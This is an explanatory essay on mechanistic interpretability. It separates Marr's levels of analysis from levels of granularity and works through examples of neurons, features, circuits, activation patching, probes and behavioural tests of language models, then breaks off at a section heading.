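# Levels of Analysis and Levels of Granularity in Neural Network Interpretability

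## Two meanings of "level" in explanations of a network

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Training determines its numerical settings, called weights, so its engineers can read every number in it and still not know how those numbers produce an answer. Researchers who study the numbers directly call their work mechanistic interpretability, and they often talk about levels. They might write, for example, "We move from neurons to higher-level features." Neurons are the smallest units of a network. Features are patterns of activity, often spread over many neurons, that researchers take to represent something in the input, such as a colour or a language.

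When researchers say they have moved to a different level of explanation, they can mean that the parts they describe have changed in size, for example from single neurons to patterns across many. They can also mean that the kind of explanation has changed, from describing the machinery to describing what it computes or the procedure it uses. Researchers can make either change without the other, but the field's vocabulary makes the two hard to separate. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe researchers looking for "more abstract, distributed, or coarse-grained decompositions" of networks, which lists abstraction alongside size. They also use "level of analysis" to discuss how finely to divide a network, though the term has an older and quite different meaning in cognitive science.

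### Levels of analysis

The older meaning comes from the vision scientist David Marr (1982). Marr thought that earlier work on vision, whether on neurons or computer programs, lacked an account of the problem a visual system has to solve. He held that completely understanding an information-processing device requires answering three kinds of question about it, and he used a supermarket cash register as his example.

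The computational level concerns what the device computes and why. The register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for two piles separately should come to the same total as paying for them together, and buying an item and then returning it should cost nothing. Marr calls it a theorem that these rules define addition. This is slightly too strong, since a register that wrapped round to zero at $1,000 would obey all four, but Marr still explains the choice of function by the needs of the shop.

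Questions at the algorithmic level concern representations and the sequence of operations on them. The register could hold its numbers as decimal digits, add the rightmost digits first, and carry when a sum exceeds 9. To add 47 and 38, it adds 7 and 8, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8, for a total of 85. It would need a different carrying rule for binary digits and an entirely different procedure for Roman numerals. The representation also affects which facts are easy to see. A power of two is easy to recognize in binary but not in decimal, and the reverse is true for a power of ten.

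The implementational level describes what carries out the algorithm. In *Marr's Three Levels*, McClamrock (1991) fills in the example by suggesting that each decimal digit might be the position of a metal wheel with ten notches, or a binary code held in the electrical states of a circuit. Both can run the same carrying procedure, as can a child with a pencil. The parts that carry out an algorithm can also be virtual, as when one program runs on top of another. In neural networks, researchers usually go no lower than weights and activations (the values that the network computes for a given input), although these are themselves numbers that software handles on a chip.

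Marr's computational level covers both what a system computes and why, but his readers tend to drop the "why". Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, argue for restoring it. Their example is the neural integrator, a network of brainstem cells that helps to steer the eyes. The cells receive signals that code the eye's velocity, integrate them over time, and produce signals that code its position. Integration is the right function because the eye's change of position is the integral of its velocity, so cells that multiplied or factorized would send the eye to the wrong place. By this standard, a computational-level account of a network needs both a formula that matches its outputs and a reason, from the task or the data, why that function suits the job.

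Marr's levels are only loosely coupled, because an answer at one level narrows the choice at the next without settling it. All three answers describe the same object. The hardware realizes the algorithm, and the algorithm, in its setting, realizes the computation. *Levels* (Craver, 2015) illustrates the role of the setting with a device that subtracts. If its inputs are logarithms, its output is the logarithm of a quotient, since log 8 − log 2 = log 4. The device is now doing division, though its procedure and hardware have not changed. The procedure realizes the division but is not a smaller part of it.

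### Levels of organization

Parts and wholes form another kind of hierarchy, in which the items at each level are composed of items from the level below. Craver's main example is a rat learning its way through a maze. One component of the system that does the learning is the hippocampus, a brain region thought to form a map of the maze. Changes in the synapses, the junctions between cells, help to explain how the hippocampus acquires the map. NMDA receptors, proteins at those synapses, contribute to the changes. The items get smaller at each level down, whereas Marr's levels all describe the whole cash register.

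Bechtel and Shagrir write that Marr's levels are "levels of analysis, not levels of organization". McClamrock accepts the distinction but argues that Marr conflates the two in his own scheme.

Craver counts something as a component only if it contributes to what the whole is doing, so levels of organization apply only within a particular system. The question of which ranks higher, the hippocampus or some part of the kidney, therefore has no answer. A component is smaller than the whole it belongs to, but being smaller does not by itself put something at a lower level. Likewise, a neuron in layer 3 of a neural network is at a lower level than layer 3 because it is part of that layer, but it is not at a lower level than a larger unit in layer 20, because it is not part of that unit. Layer 20 comes later in the processing than layer 3, but it is not at a higher level of organization.

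The two relations also differ in what can change independently. A part can stay exactly the same while the whole behaves differently because other parts have changed, so a complete account of one component may not be enough to determine the network's behaviour. With realization, the network's algorithm and the function it computes cannot change unless its inputs, weights, activations or the setting in which it works also change.

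### The parts of a transformer

Most current interpretability work concerns transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token's position, which it updates in a series of steps called layers. This list is called the residual stream. The list of activations at any one place in the network is called an activation vector.

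Each layer has two sublayers, attention and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, and each adds its output to the running list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update for layer *n*, leaving aside a rescaling step, as

hₙ = hₙ₋₁ + Attnₙ(hₙ₋₁) + MLPₙ(h′ₙ),

where h′ₙ is the list after attention has made its addition. The stream at any layer is therefore the initial encoding of the token plus everything that the sublayers have added so far. This is convenient for researchers, who can treat the final state as a sum and ask what each term put in.

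An attention sublayer contains several attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. For each position, a head computes weights over the positions available to it and adds a weighted mixture of their information to the position it is updating. The MLP sublayer handles each position separately. It multiplies the activation vector by a matrix to get a longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry (the original design replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length. Researchers usually call the entries of that longer list the neurons of a transformer. Neurons, heads, MLP sublayers and layers are all components, meaning parts that the architecture fixes before training.

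A direction, by contrast, is something researchers have to look for. It is a fixed list of numbers, as long as the activation vector. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products measures how strongly the vector points in that direction. A single neuron is the special case in which the direction has a one in one place and zeros everywhere else. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations, very often a direction, that predicts the presence of some concept and causally influences behaviour connected with it. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use "feature" both for the pattern inside the network and for the thing the pattern stands for, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. The first sense is more useful in discussions of granularity, because the thing the pattern stands for is not part of the network.

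Researchers turned from neurons to features largely because many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network encodes more features than its activation vector has dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles to one another. For example, three features can be represented in a two-dimensional space by three arrows of length one, set 120 degrees apart. If only feature A is active, the reading along A is 1 and the readings along B and C are −0.5, so a rule that ignores negative readings correctly identifies which feature is active. If A and B are both active, each reads 0.5 and C reads −1, so the rule still works. If all three are active, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero. The scheme therefore works as long as all three features are seldom active together. A space with thousands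 of dimensions has room for a great many directions that are nearly at right angles, and the interference between any two of them can be small.

Superposition would explain why single neurons are hard to interpret, since each would help represent many features, but it remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues note that neurons can respond to unrelated things even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, so this behavior is not by itself evidence of superposition.

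If the hypothesis is right, neurons do not nest inside features the way they nest inside an MLP sublayer, because one neuron belongs to many features at once. Features may still count as larger parts. In Craver's account, a synapse consists of a piece of one cell, a piece of another and the gap between them, and these form a single thing because of the job they do together. A feature spread over several hundred neurons might be a unit in the same way, if someone shows that the pattern does a job.

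A circuit is a subset of components or features, with the connections between them, that researchers hold responsible for a given behaviour. Its nodes can be whole MLP sublayers in one study and individual features in another, so the word "circuit" does not indicate a particular level of granularity.

Much of the evidence that one part matters more than another comes from activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with the value it had on another input. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". A researcher runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves the output of one attention head, then runs the Colosseum prompt, replaces the head's output with the saved one, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the head's output carries information that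 helps the model choose between the two cities. If the answer doesn't change, the head may be irrelevant, or other components may carry the same information.

Researchers can patch a neuron, a head, a whole layer, or only the part of an activation vector that lies along one direction, and this choice sets the granularity of the finding. The finding shows where something that matters to the answer is located, but not what the head does with its input. The head might look up the city, or it might pass along the result of a lookup that an earlier component performed.

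### A test for telling them apart

Usually, moving from a set of items to something made of them changes the granularity, while asking a different question about the same item changes the level of analysis.

When researchers move from neurons to higher-level features, the grain becomes coarser if a feature consists of the joint activity of, say, 500 neurons. If the feature lines up with a single neuron, the grain stays the same. Whether the level of analysis changes depends on what the researchers ask. If they used to say "this neuron responds to the colour blue" and now say "this direction responds to the colour blue", they are asking the same question about a different part of the network, so the level of analysis hasn't changed.

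The same attention head can be described at all three levels of analysis. A description of its weights and the attention patterns they produce on various sentences is at the implementation level. At the algorithmic level, the head might find a name earlier in the text and copy it forward, as one step in a procedure for predicting the next word. At the computational level, copying names is a good way to predict text because people are likely to repeat a name they have already written.

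The level of analysis and the level of granularity can change at the same time, as when a researcher goes from the weights of individual neurons to the procedure that a large group of them carries out. Each change then has to be tested separately. If patching the whole group changes the output, that supports the claim that the group is the right unit, but it doesn't show which procedure the group carries out, because several procedures could produce the same change.

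"High-level" has a third use, which describes how abstract a feature's content is. In this sense, a feature for honesty is higher-level than a feature for an edge in an image. How abstract a feature is does not determine how many neurons it involves or what kind of question the researcher is asking.

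## Marr's cash register and the confusion inside the three-level scheme

Some of the confusion comes from Marr's scheme itself. McClamrock argues that moving down one of Marr's levels usually changes the account in two ways at once. It divides the machine into smaller pieces, and it describes those pieces by their own local properties instead of their role in something larger. The two changes are easy to mistake for one because they so often occur together.

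### Grain and context

Changing grain means moving between levels of organization. A coarse account describes each part only by its inputs and outputs. For example, someone reading a Lisp program can see that the command car(students) returns the first name on a list of students without knowing how the computer stores the list. Such an account is good as long as each part does roughly what it should under normal conditions. An adder that fails only on enormous sums still counts as an adder for most purposes, but one that fails on anything above 7 does not.

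A change of context, by contrast, moves between describing a part locally and describing its function in a larger system. One of McClamrock's examples is an air valve in a carburettor, which is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. Examining the valve on a workbench would not reveal which it is, because the difference lies in the rest of the engine. Calling it a throttle describes its function, while calling it a flap that pivots in a pipe describes it locally. What counts as local depends on where one starts. For a Lisp programmer, "get the first item on the list" is a local description of a step whose function might be to find the student with the best mark. For someone reading the processor's instructions underneath, the same phrase already describes the function of a string of instructions that might do another job in another program.

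McClamrock compares machine language with assembly language to show that a description can change from local to functional without changing in grain. Machine language is the series of raw numbers that a processor runs. Assembly language replaces each number with a label for the job it does at that point in the program. On the 6502, the chip in the Apple II computer, the number 169 can be an instruction to load the number that comes next. The sequence 169, 169 therefore means "load the number 169", and a programmer writes it in assembly as LDA #169. The same number does two different jobs, and only the assembly version shows this. It still has two items of the same size, so the grain is unchanged.

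In the cash register example, Marr's step from the computational to the algorithmic level changes the description from numbers to symbols and from a single act to a series of steps. "It adds 47 and 38" describes a single act on numbers, while "It combines the digits 7 and 8, writes 5 and carries 1, then combines 4, 3 and 1" describes a series of steps on symbols. Either change can be made alone. "It turns the numerals 47 and 38 into the numeral 85" describes symbols but still treats the addition as a single act. "It adds 7 and 8 to get 15, adds 40 and 30 to get 70, and then adds 15 and 70" divides the addition into steps but still describes numbers.

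The step from the algorithm to the implementation also combines two changes. The researcher breaks down operations that the algorithm treats as basic, and switches from describing symbols to describing physical mechanisms. Here too, the first change can happen without the second. If another program carries out these basic operations, breaking them down reveals more symbols.

Marr's three levels could be levels of organization, degrees of context, or both, and each reading has a problem. If they are levels of organization, the scheme rules out systems with levels nested inside levels. Ordinary computers have such nested levels, and McClamrock sees no reason to expect that brains don't. If they are only degrees of context, the scheme leaves out that a procedure for adding is finer-grained than the addition it performs. If they are both, the scheme combines two changes that programmers make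 separately whenever they translate machine code into assembly.

The confusion affected an early argument about neural networks. In 1985 the psychologist Donald Broadbent and the network modellers James McClelland and David Rumelhart disagreed about where their theories belonged in Marr's scheme. Broadbent put the standard theories of cognitive psychology at the algorithmic level, which left the networks as mere implementation. McClelland and Rumelhart claimed the algorithmic level for their networks, which made them direct rivals of Broadbent's model. McClamrock thinks the dispute was unnecessary because both sides assumed there was only one algorithmic level. A network might carry out the basic steps of some coarser procedure, and both the network's procedure and the coarser one would then be algorithms.

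### The same three questions at every grain

McClamrock's repair is to let investigation determine how many levels of organization a system has. A system might have no level that an algorithm describes well, or one, or a dozen. At each such level, a researcher can ask what the procedure is, what its parts contribute to the larger system, and what carries out the steps that the procedure takes as basic. These are recognizably Marr's algorithmic, computational and implementational questions, but each now applies at every grain.

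The cash register makes a convenient test. Suppose that it is a mechanical one, with a wheel for each decimal place.

| Question | The whole register | One digit column |
|---|---|---|
| What does it do, and why? | Adds prices, because shoppers expect a bill to behave like a sum | Takes two digits and a carry and gives back a digit and a new carry, because the register needs this from every column |
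| How? | Writes numbers as decimal digits and works from right to left, passing on each carry | Starts at one digit, counts on by the other digit and then by the carry, and notes whether the count went past 9 |
| In what? | A row of wheels, each with a catch that can nudge its neighbour | One wheel with ten notches, and its catch |

A column's function is as definite as the register's. If the two digits are *a* and *b* and the incoming carry is *c*, the column computes *t* = *a* + *b* + *c*. When *t* is below 10, it writes *t* and carries 0. Otherwise, it writes *t* − 10 and carries 1. The carry never exceeds 1, because the largest possible total is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. In 47 + 38, for example, the tens column receives 4, 3 and 1 and outputs 8 with a carry of 0.

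The column could instead look up its answer in a stored list of 200 entries, one for each pair of digits with each possible carry (10 × 10 × 2). The register's own procedure of working from right to left and carrying would not change. The question of which algorithm the column uses therefore has more than one possible answer, even though the column is only a part of the machine.

Marr's usual answers fall in different parts of this table. The register adds, it adds by carrying from column to column, and each digit is the position of a notched wheel. The first answer describes the whole machine and the last describes a piece of one column, although the reader may think that only the question has changed.

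A researcher who starts from an algorithm could move to a finer or coarser grain, or to a more local or more functional description. Together with the starting point, those four moves should give five perspectives rather than three. McClamrock argues that two of the moves are unavailable. An algorithm, as he understands it, already handles its symbols by their form alone, so the rule for carrying applies to the marks 7 and 8 whatever they count. The description therefore cannot be made more local, and the only way down is to break the basic operations into parts. In the upward direction, a researcher has to look at function before moving to a coarser grain, because knowing which small parts belong together in a larger unit takes some idea of what they do for the whole.

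The argument about the downward direction is close to a matter of definition, but the argument about the upward direction depends on how research usually goes. The upward argument is weaker for artificial networks, where a researcher can record every activation, group the neurons whose activity rises and falls together, and only then ask what the groups are for. Some groups may turn out to be useless, but the researcher has still moved to a coarser grain without an account of function, which is one of the moves McClamrock thought the practice of research would discourage.

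### Whether Marr's levels were ever about size

Neuroscientists had made a similar complaint. In *What Is Computational Neuroscience?*, Churchland, Koch and Sejnowski (1988) compared Marr's three levels with the structures anatomists find in a nervous system, from molecules, membranes and synapses up to maps and whole systems. They judged the fit "poor and confusing". One can ask what a structure at any of these scales contributes to the wider computation, so there are many levels of implementation, each with its own task, and probably many levels of algorithm as well.

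The same item can count as either computation or implementation. An action potential is the brief electrical pulse that a neuron sends to other cells. For the receiving neurons, only the arrival of a pulse matters, so the details of the pulse are the implementation of a yes-or-no signal. At the scale of the ions that flow across the cell's membrane, the pulse results from combining many sources of information, so it looks like a computation. Churchland and colleagues conclude that the label depends on the question and on whether one is looking up or down the levels of organization.

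Defenders of Marr reply that he never made the claim under attack. In *Leveling the Field*, Kersten, West and Brook classify theories of levels by whether the things at each level are items in the world or items in a theory, and by whether the author uses levels to describe how a mind is organized or to guide how people study it. Marr's levels are sets of questions that organize an inquiry, so they are theoretical on both counts. The AI pioneer Allen Newell holds the opposite position on both, with levels that are layers of real components, larger and slower towards the top. Other positions are mixed. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn sorts descriptions into levels, but does so to make claims about how cognition is organized. Bechtel sorts real parts of a mechanism, but which parts count depends on what an investigator is trying to explain. By this classification, Churchland and colleagues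 treat Marr's levels as if they were Newell's kind. Kersten and colleagues say that the poor fit with the brain is no surprise, since Marr's levels "are not meant to fit with brain organization".

This answers the complaint about numbers, because three kinds of question do not imply three sizes of part, any more than "who", "where" and "when" imply three sizes of event. The neuroscientists' constructive point, that the questions recur at every scale, still stands, and a defender of Marr can accept it.

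Bechtel and Shagrir make the same defence, but they base it on what each kind of question contributes. Questions at the computational level explain why the system computes what it does, by identifying a match between the system and its surroundings. In the neural integrator, the velocity and position signals have the same mathematical relation as the eye's actual velocity and position. An eye that turns at 20 degrees per second for half a second, then back at 10 degrees per second for half a second, ends up 5 degrees from where it started, and the cells have to compute the same 5 degrees from their velocity signals.

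That correspondence also guided the discovery. Electrical recordings had shown that the cells turn velocity signals into position signals, and theorists inferred the function from what they knew about moving eyes. Bechtel and Shagrir concede that Marr was too optimistic about how often the environment provides such clear clues. For a network trained on text, the clues would come from the text and the training objective, and they are seldom as clear as the geometry of an eye.

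In cats, monkeys and goldfish, the cells that integrate horizontal eye movements seem to lie in two small clusters in the brainstem. The example therefore gives a full computational account, with both its "what" and its "why", of a very small part of an animal. The computational level can apply to parts of brains and networks as well as to whole ones.

The same freedom exists at the algorithmic level. Bechtel and Shagrir take an algorithm to be a pattern of organization that gives the same result in many different materials. In one such pattern, two units suppress each other. The biologist John Tyson and his collaborators modelled this arrangement, which is common in gene regulation, and found that it can act as a switch that needs a strong input to turn on and then stays on until the input falls well below that strength. Neuroscientists use similar diagrams with whole brain regions as the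 units, where another common pattern helps distant regions keep their activity in step. Both accounts leave open what the units are, and they are algorithmic because of the kind of explanation they give, whether the units are proteins or large pieces of cortex.

The reply does not fully answer McClamrock, however. Bechtel and Shagrir say that the implementational level specifies the parts and their operations, such as neurons that excite or inhibit each other, and that the algorithmic level specifies how those parts are arranged to produce the result. Both descriptions concern things smaller than the system under study. Marr's levels may be kinds of question and still usually have answers at different grains.

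### Composition and realization

Craver works out which sort of level someone has in mind by asking what kinds of item the levels sort, what relation puts one item above another, and what puts two items on the same level. For levels of size, the items are objects, the relation is being larger, and objects of roughly the same size, such as puffins and porcupines, share a level. For Marr's levels, the items are descriptions of one system, the relation is realization, and two descriptions share a level if they answer the same kind of question.

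Levels of mechanisms, the sense of "level" that Craver considers central to neuroscience, relate the activity of a whole to the activities of its working parts. Two items are on the same level only in the sense that neither is part of the other. Almost any two things meet that condition, so being on the same level means very little. In the cash register, the tens column is on a lower level than the whole machine, and it is on the same level as the units column only in the weak sense that neither contains the other.

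The habit of treating Marr's levels as sizes has an understandable cause, which Craver calls micro-realization. The complete, organized set of parts is the same thing as the whole, described more finely. For example, the digit columns of a cash register together realize the addition of 47 and 38 when they are connected and work in sequence. Describing all the columns and how they work together therefore explains how the register adds, while describing one column only covers a smaller part and doesn't explain the addition.

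The two relations also allow different experiments. Things of different sizes can affect one another, as in Craver's example of a five-millimetre louse that attaches itself to a thirteen-metre whale. Levels of realization do not seem to affect one another in this way. The carrying procedure does not cause the register to add, since carrying out the procedure on those digits is the adding. Changing the procedure requires changing the machinery, and both change together. In activation patching, by contrast, changing one component causes changes later in the computation.

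### Two-levelism

In 1987, the philosopher William Lycan used the word "two-levelism" for the view that explanations of the mind come in two levels, one cognitive and one neural. In the blog post *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini accuses Marr of two-levelism and argues that adding a computational level does not avoid the problem. A computer's processor contains components for arithmetic and storage, which contain logic circuits, which in turn contain logic gates. At each level, we can ask what the thing computes, by which algorithm, and how the parts below implement it. An account with only one level for the algorithm and one for the hardware omits most of these levels.

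Piccinini is more cautious about brains than about computers. Brains also have systems within systems, and we can always ask what a part does and how, but in his view it does not follow that every part computes something, as he thinks Churchland and Sejnowski assume. Artificial networks are closer to the computers he describes in this respect, because their neurons, heads and layers all do arithmetic on numbers. We can therefore always say what function a part computes, though the answer may be trivial.

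It is doubtful that Marr himself was a two-levelist. In a comment on the post, Basileios Kroustallis replied that Marr accepted higher and lower stages within the neural account, from single neurons up to brain areas. On this reading, Marr held only that even a complete neural account needs a computational one as well. The charge applies better to people who borrow the scheme. Anyone with only one category for "implementation" and one for "algorithm" will be tempted to put neurons in the first and everything larger in the second. A group of 500 neurons then seems to be a new kind of explanation, though it is only a larger part of the network.

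### How independent the two kinds of level are

Vilas and colleagues, who apply Marr's scheme to interpretability, call levels of analysis and levels of granularity orthogonal, and the cash register table partly supports them. Every cell has an answer, and we can change the grain without changing the kind of question, and vice versa, so the two are distinct. But they are not orthogonal in a stricter sense, because a choice of one can limit the choices for the other.

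The question "how" is the clearest link between levels of analysis and levels of granularity. Zednik, in *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science*, reads Marr's three levels as questions about one mechanism. The computational question is what the mechanism does and why, the algorithmic question is how it does it, in terms of the operations of its components, and the implementational question is where in the mechanism those operations take place. On this reading, stating an algorithm requires naming operations smaller than the whole. In the table, the answer to "how" for the register is an ordered list of what the columns do, and the same facts appear again as the answer to "what" for a single column.

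The algorithm therefore determines which smaller parts a researcher can ask about. A register could add 38 to 47 by counting up 38 steps from 47. It might still display the total in decimal digits, but its procedure would have no step that combines two digits in a column with a carry.

The "why" question leads in the opposite direction, to things outside the item. The register adds because of what shoppers expect, and a column handles carries because the register that contains it needs it to. Zednik notes that researchers who study mechanisms commonly look for a larger system in which the mechanism has a role. In general, then, a full account of an item requires looking at what contains it for the reason and at its components for the procedure. The kind of question determines whether the answer will mention things larger or smaller than the item, but not the grain of the item itself.

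Grain also limits the questions one can ask at either end of the scale. At the fine end, a procedure cannot be divided into further steps. One can ask what the catch on a wheel does, but levers and friction explain how it does it, and there is no algorithm to find. At the coarse end, a researcher can merge the steps of a procedure until only its input and output remain, which leaves a statement of the function. Coarsening alone can therefore lead from "how" to "what". It cannot lead to "why", because that answer depends on the shop, and merging steps inside the register adds no information about the shop.

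People often confuse this issue with a separate one, the dependence between Marr's own levels. Marr thought that one could work out a system's task and algorithm largely without reference to its hardware. Churchland and colleagues accept that a known algorithm can run on many different machines, but deny that a researcher can therefore discover which algorithm a particular brain uses without studying the brain, since the number of possible algorithms is vast and the neural facts do most to narrow it. Churchland and Sejnowski (1990), in *Neural Representation and Neural Computation*, also argue that levels of analysis are not independent in connectionist models, the networks of that period. These arguments concern how an answer to one of Marr's questions constrains the answer to another, so they would apply even to a researcher who always studied parts of the same size. Marr's scheme is still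 disputed. Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, part of a debate in a physiology journal, rejected it for neuroscience after years of revering it.

Identifying the parts of a network helps narrow down its algorithm, but it is easy to overrate how much the parts reveal. Suppose a researcher opens the register and correctly identifies every digit column. This rules out the counting procedure and makes right-to-left addition likely. But if the catches between the wheels are missing, the register adds 47 and 38 to get 75, because the units column writes 5 and the carry never reaches the tens column. The register has the columns that the carrying procedure requires, yet it does not add correctly. As Bechtel and Shagrir observe, the same parts in a different arrangement produce a different result, so the researcher still has to establish how the columns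 are connected before claiming to know the algorithm.

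## Surveys that sort interpretability methods by Marr's levels

Several recent surveys use Marr's levels to organize interpretability methods. The scheme is a useful reminder that locating a network's parts is only some of the work. However, Marr's levels classify questions, and researchers can use one method to answer questions at different levels. For example, they might patch a neuron to learn where a network stores a fact, or to test a theory about what the neuron does with it. Assigning each method a single level therefore requires another criterion, which is often the size of the unit studied.

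### Where the surveys draw the lines

*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) places the analysis of single neurons at the implementational level. Its main example is a project in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations of neurons in a smaller model, GPT-2, such as that a neuron responds to words about the military. The explanations matched the behaviour of more than 1,000 neurons well, with a correlation of at least 0.8, but failed for the vast majority.

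Keller and Eisenmann put circuit analysis at the algorithmic level, and they mean circuits made of features spread over many neurons. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they traced features for Texas and then for Austin. Keller and Eisenmann don't assign a level to linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations.

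The account of the military neuron describes what one neuron responds to, while the account of the Dallas circuit describes how a set of features carries out two steps. The Dallas account is algorithmic only because it describes steps, and it would still be algorithmic if single neurons carried them out.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) review neuroscience methods that interpretability could borrow. They first recommend several "levels of analysis" for the brain: behaviour, the connectome (the map of all the connections between neurons), population codes and single-neuron codes. These are things to study, and they differ mainly in size. They then adopt Marr's levels, which are questions one could ask about any of these things.

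Their implementational level covers methods that locate a function in some part of the network, measure what a single component responds to, or disable a component to see what fails. Their algorithmic level covers probes, sparse autoencoders (which break activations down into many features) and the geometry of populations, meaning the arrangement of a group of neurons' activity patterns for different inputs. The sorting does not strictly follow size, because they count whole layers, and in brains whole populations and areas, as parts that implement an algorithm. Their example of an implementational claim is about "a set of neurons encoding the number of the subject".

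He et al. use two examples about birds to argue for starting at the computational level. The first is Marr's advice to study aerodynamics before feathers when trying to understand flight. That advice is about kinds of question, since aerodynamics explains why a wing needs the shape it has. The second is that researchers should study flocking in groups, because nobody could discover a rule like "steer to the average heading of your neighbors" from one bird alone. This is an argument about parts and wholes, since a flock is made of birds. The rule is also a procedure that each bird follows, and it explains how a flock holds together. A computational account would explain what flocking achieves, perhaps protection from predators, and watching a larger group is not enough to reveal that.

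In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use "level of analysis" for the choice between neurons, features and circuits, which they want researchers to treat as a hypothesis. Someone who finds a neuron that responds selectively to one thing should check whether the rest of the population carries the same information. This happens in the prefrontal cortex, where researchers can still read the details of a task from the remaining cells after excluding the selective ones.

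This is good advice about grain, but Hu and colleagues also cite Marr for the idea that a mechanism may be stable at one such level and unstable at another. Marr's scheme fits their example of circuits whose procedure persists while the components change. It does not fit their example of features that vary between training runs while the larger spaces containing them recur, because in that case a coarse part is more stable than a fine one and nobody has described a procedure. Elsewhere they carefully distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does, a distinction that applies to units of any size.

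Williams and colleagues, who also use "level of analysis" for grain, reject the search for a single right way to divide a network. They point out that biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without treating any one of them as the correct level. They conclude that the best division depends on whether the researcher wants to control the network's outputs, understand how it generalizes or detect deception. Their argument is persuasive about grain, but it doesn't cover what kinds of question to ask. A researcher could accept many ways of dividing a network and still only ask where things happen.

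Researchers also sort descriptions by how abstract they are. Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) identifies one general scheme behind circuits that had looked different, and places it at the computational level. The paper uses Marr's levels only to look back at earlier disagreements. However many circuits the scheme covers, though, it describes how the network adds, which belongs at Marr's algorithmic level.

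*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) assigns nearly all research on a network's internals to the implementational level, including work on neurons, circuits, sparse autoencoders and population geometry. For the algorithmic level, it recommends behavioural experiments like those psychologists run on people. For instance, models that process images easily find an object that differs from its neighbours in one obvious way, but when only a combination of properties distinguishes the object, they do worse as the number of other objects grows. Ku and colleagues infer from this behaviour alone that the models process the objects in parallel and that shared properties interfere, which is an algorithmic claim about the entire network.

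However, their rule has a drawback. Under implementation, they also mention a "distributed, multi-part" algorithm for recalling facts, which belongs there only because researchers found it by looking inside the network.

### Three claims, filed again

Sorting individual claims by the question they answer gives different results from sorting methods by the size of their units.

Consider first a claim about one neuron. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, discuss the hypothesis that MLP sublayers store facts as pairs, in which a "key" detects a pattern and a "value" supplies the associated information. In the simplest version, each neuron holds one pair. If *x* is the activation vector, *k* the neuron's input weights and *v* its output weights, the neuron adds

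max(0, *k* · *x*) *v*

to the residual stream, where *k* · *x* measures how strongly *x* points in the direction *k*. Suppose that *k* · *x* is 2 when the vector encodes "France" and negative for every other country, and that each unit of *v* raises the score of "Paris" by 1.5. The neuron then adds 3 to the score of "Paris" when the text mentions France, and nothing when it mentions Italy.

The claim that a neuron raises the score of "Paris" when the country is France is algorithmic, even though it concerns a single neuron, because it describes a step in a procedure. A description of the neuron's position and weights would be implementational. GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2's neurons fall in between, because they give the condition that activates a neuron but not what the neuron does next.

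The truth probe that Keller and Eisenmann describe involves a much larger unit. Lennart Bürger and colleagues recorded the activations of Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta, while it processed true and false statements, and trained a linear classifier to distinguish them. With activations from layer 12, after some further processing, the classifier was right about 94% of the time on new statements. It reads the layer's whole activation vector, so this is a population method. But the finding that information about truth is easiest to read in the middle of the network is about location, and is therefore implementational.

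Keller and Eisenmann go further and say that the model uses those layers to determine whether a statement is true. That would be an algorithmic claim, because it gives the model a variable for truth and a step that sets it. The probe's accuracy does not establish this. The probe may have picked up something that only correlates with truth, and even if it found a representation of truth, later layers may not use it. To support the stronger claim, researchers would have to change the activity along the probe's direction and see whether the model's answers change as the proposed procedure predicts.

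Tests of GPT-4's "theory of mind", the ability to keep track of what others believe, are done on the whole model, the largest unit. In a typical false-belief task, a character puts an object somewhere, someone else moves it while the character is away, and the model must predict where the character will look. On forty newly written tasks, GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-old children. He and colleagues put behavioural studies at the computational level, but this score describes only behaviour, without specifying the function the model computes or explaining why the model computes it.

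At least two functions would produce the right answers. The model might report what the character has had a chance to see, or it might give the usual answer to any story with a familiar structure. To tell these apart, the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed the stories. In one, a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn, but the bag is transparent, so the character can see what is inside. GPT-3.5, an earlier model, often failed such versions, which suggests it was using the second function. But other researchers later found that models made many fewer errors when the story spelled out what transparency implies, so the models may have been tracking beliefs but lacking the information that people can see into a transparent bag. Vilas and colleagues distinguish behaviour from capacity more generally, because different underlying abilities can produce the same behaviour.

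Behavioural evidence alone can support a computational claim when researchers also explain what function the system computes and why. Ku and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. Its accuracy was 97% when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, though counting to 29 is no harder. They attribute the gap to training, which rewards a language model for predicting likely text. If 30 appears in writing more often than 29, the model will lean towards 30. The same reasoning led researchers to expect that GPT-4 would decode a simple cipher better when the hidden message was a likely sentence, and it did, with an accuracy of 51% against 13% for an unlikely string of words.

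### Neurons, circuits and modules within one level

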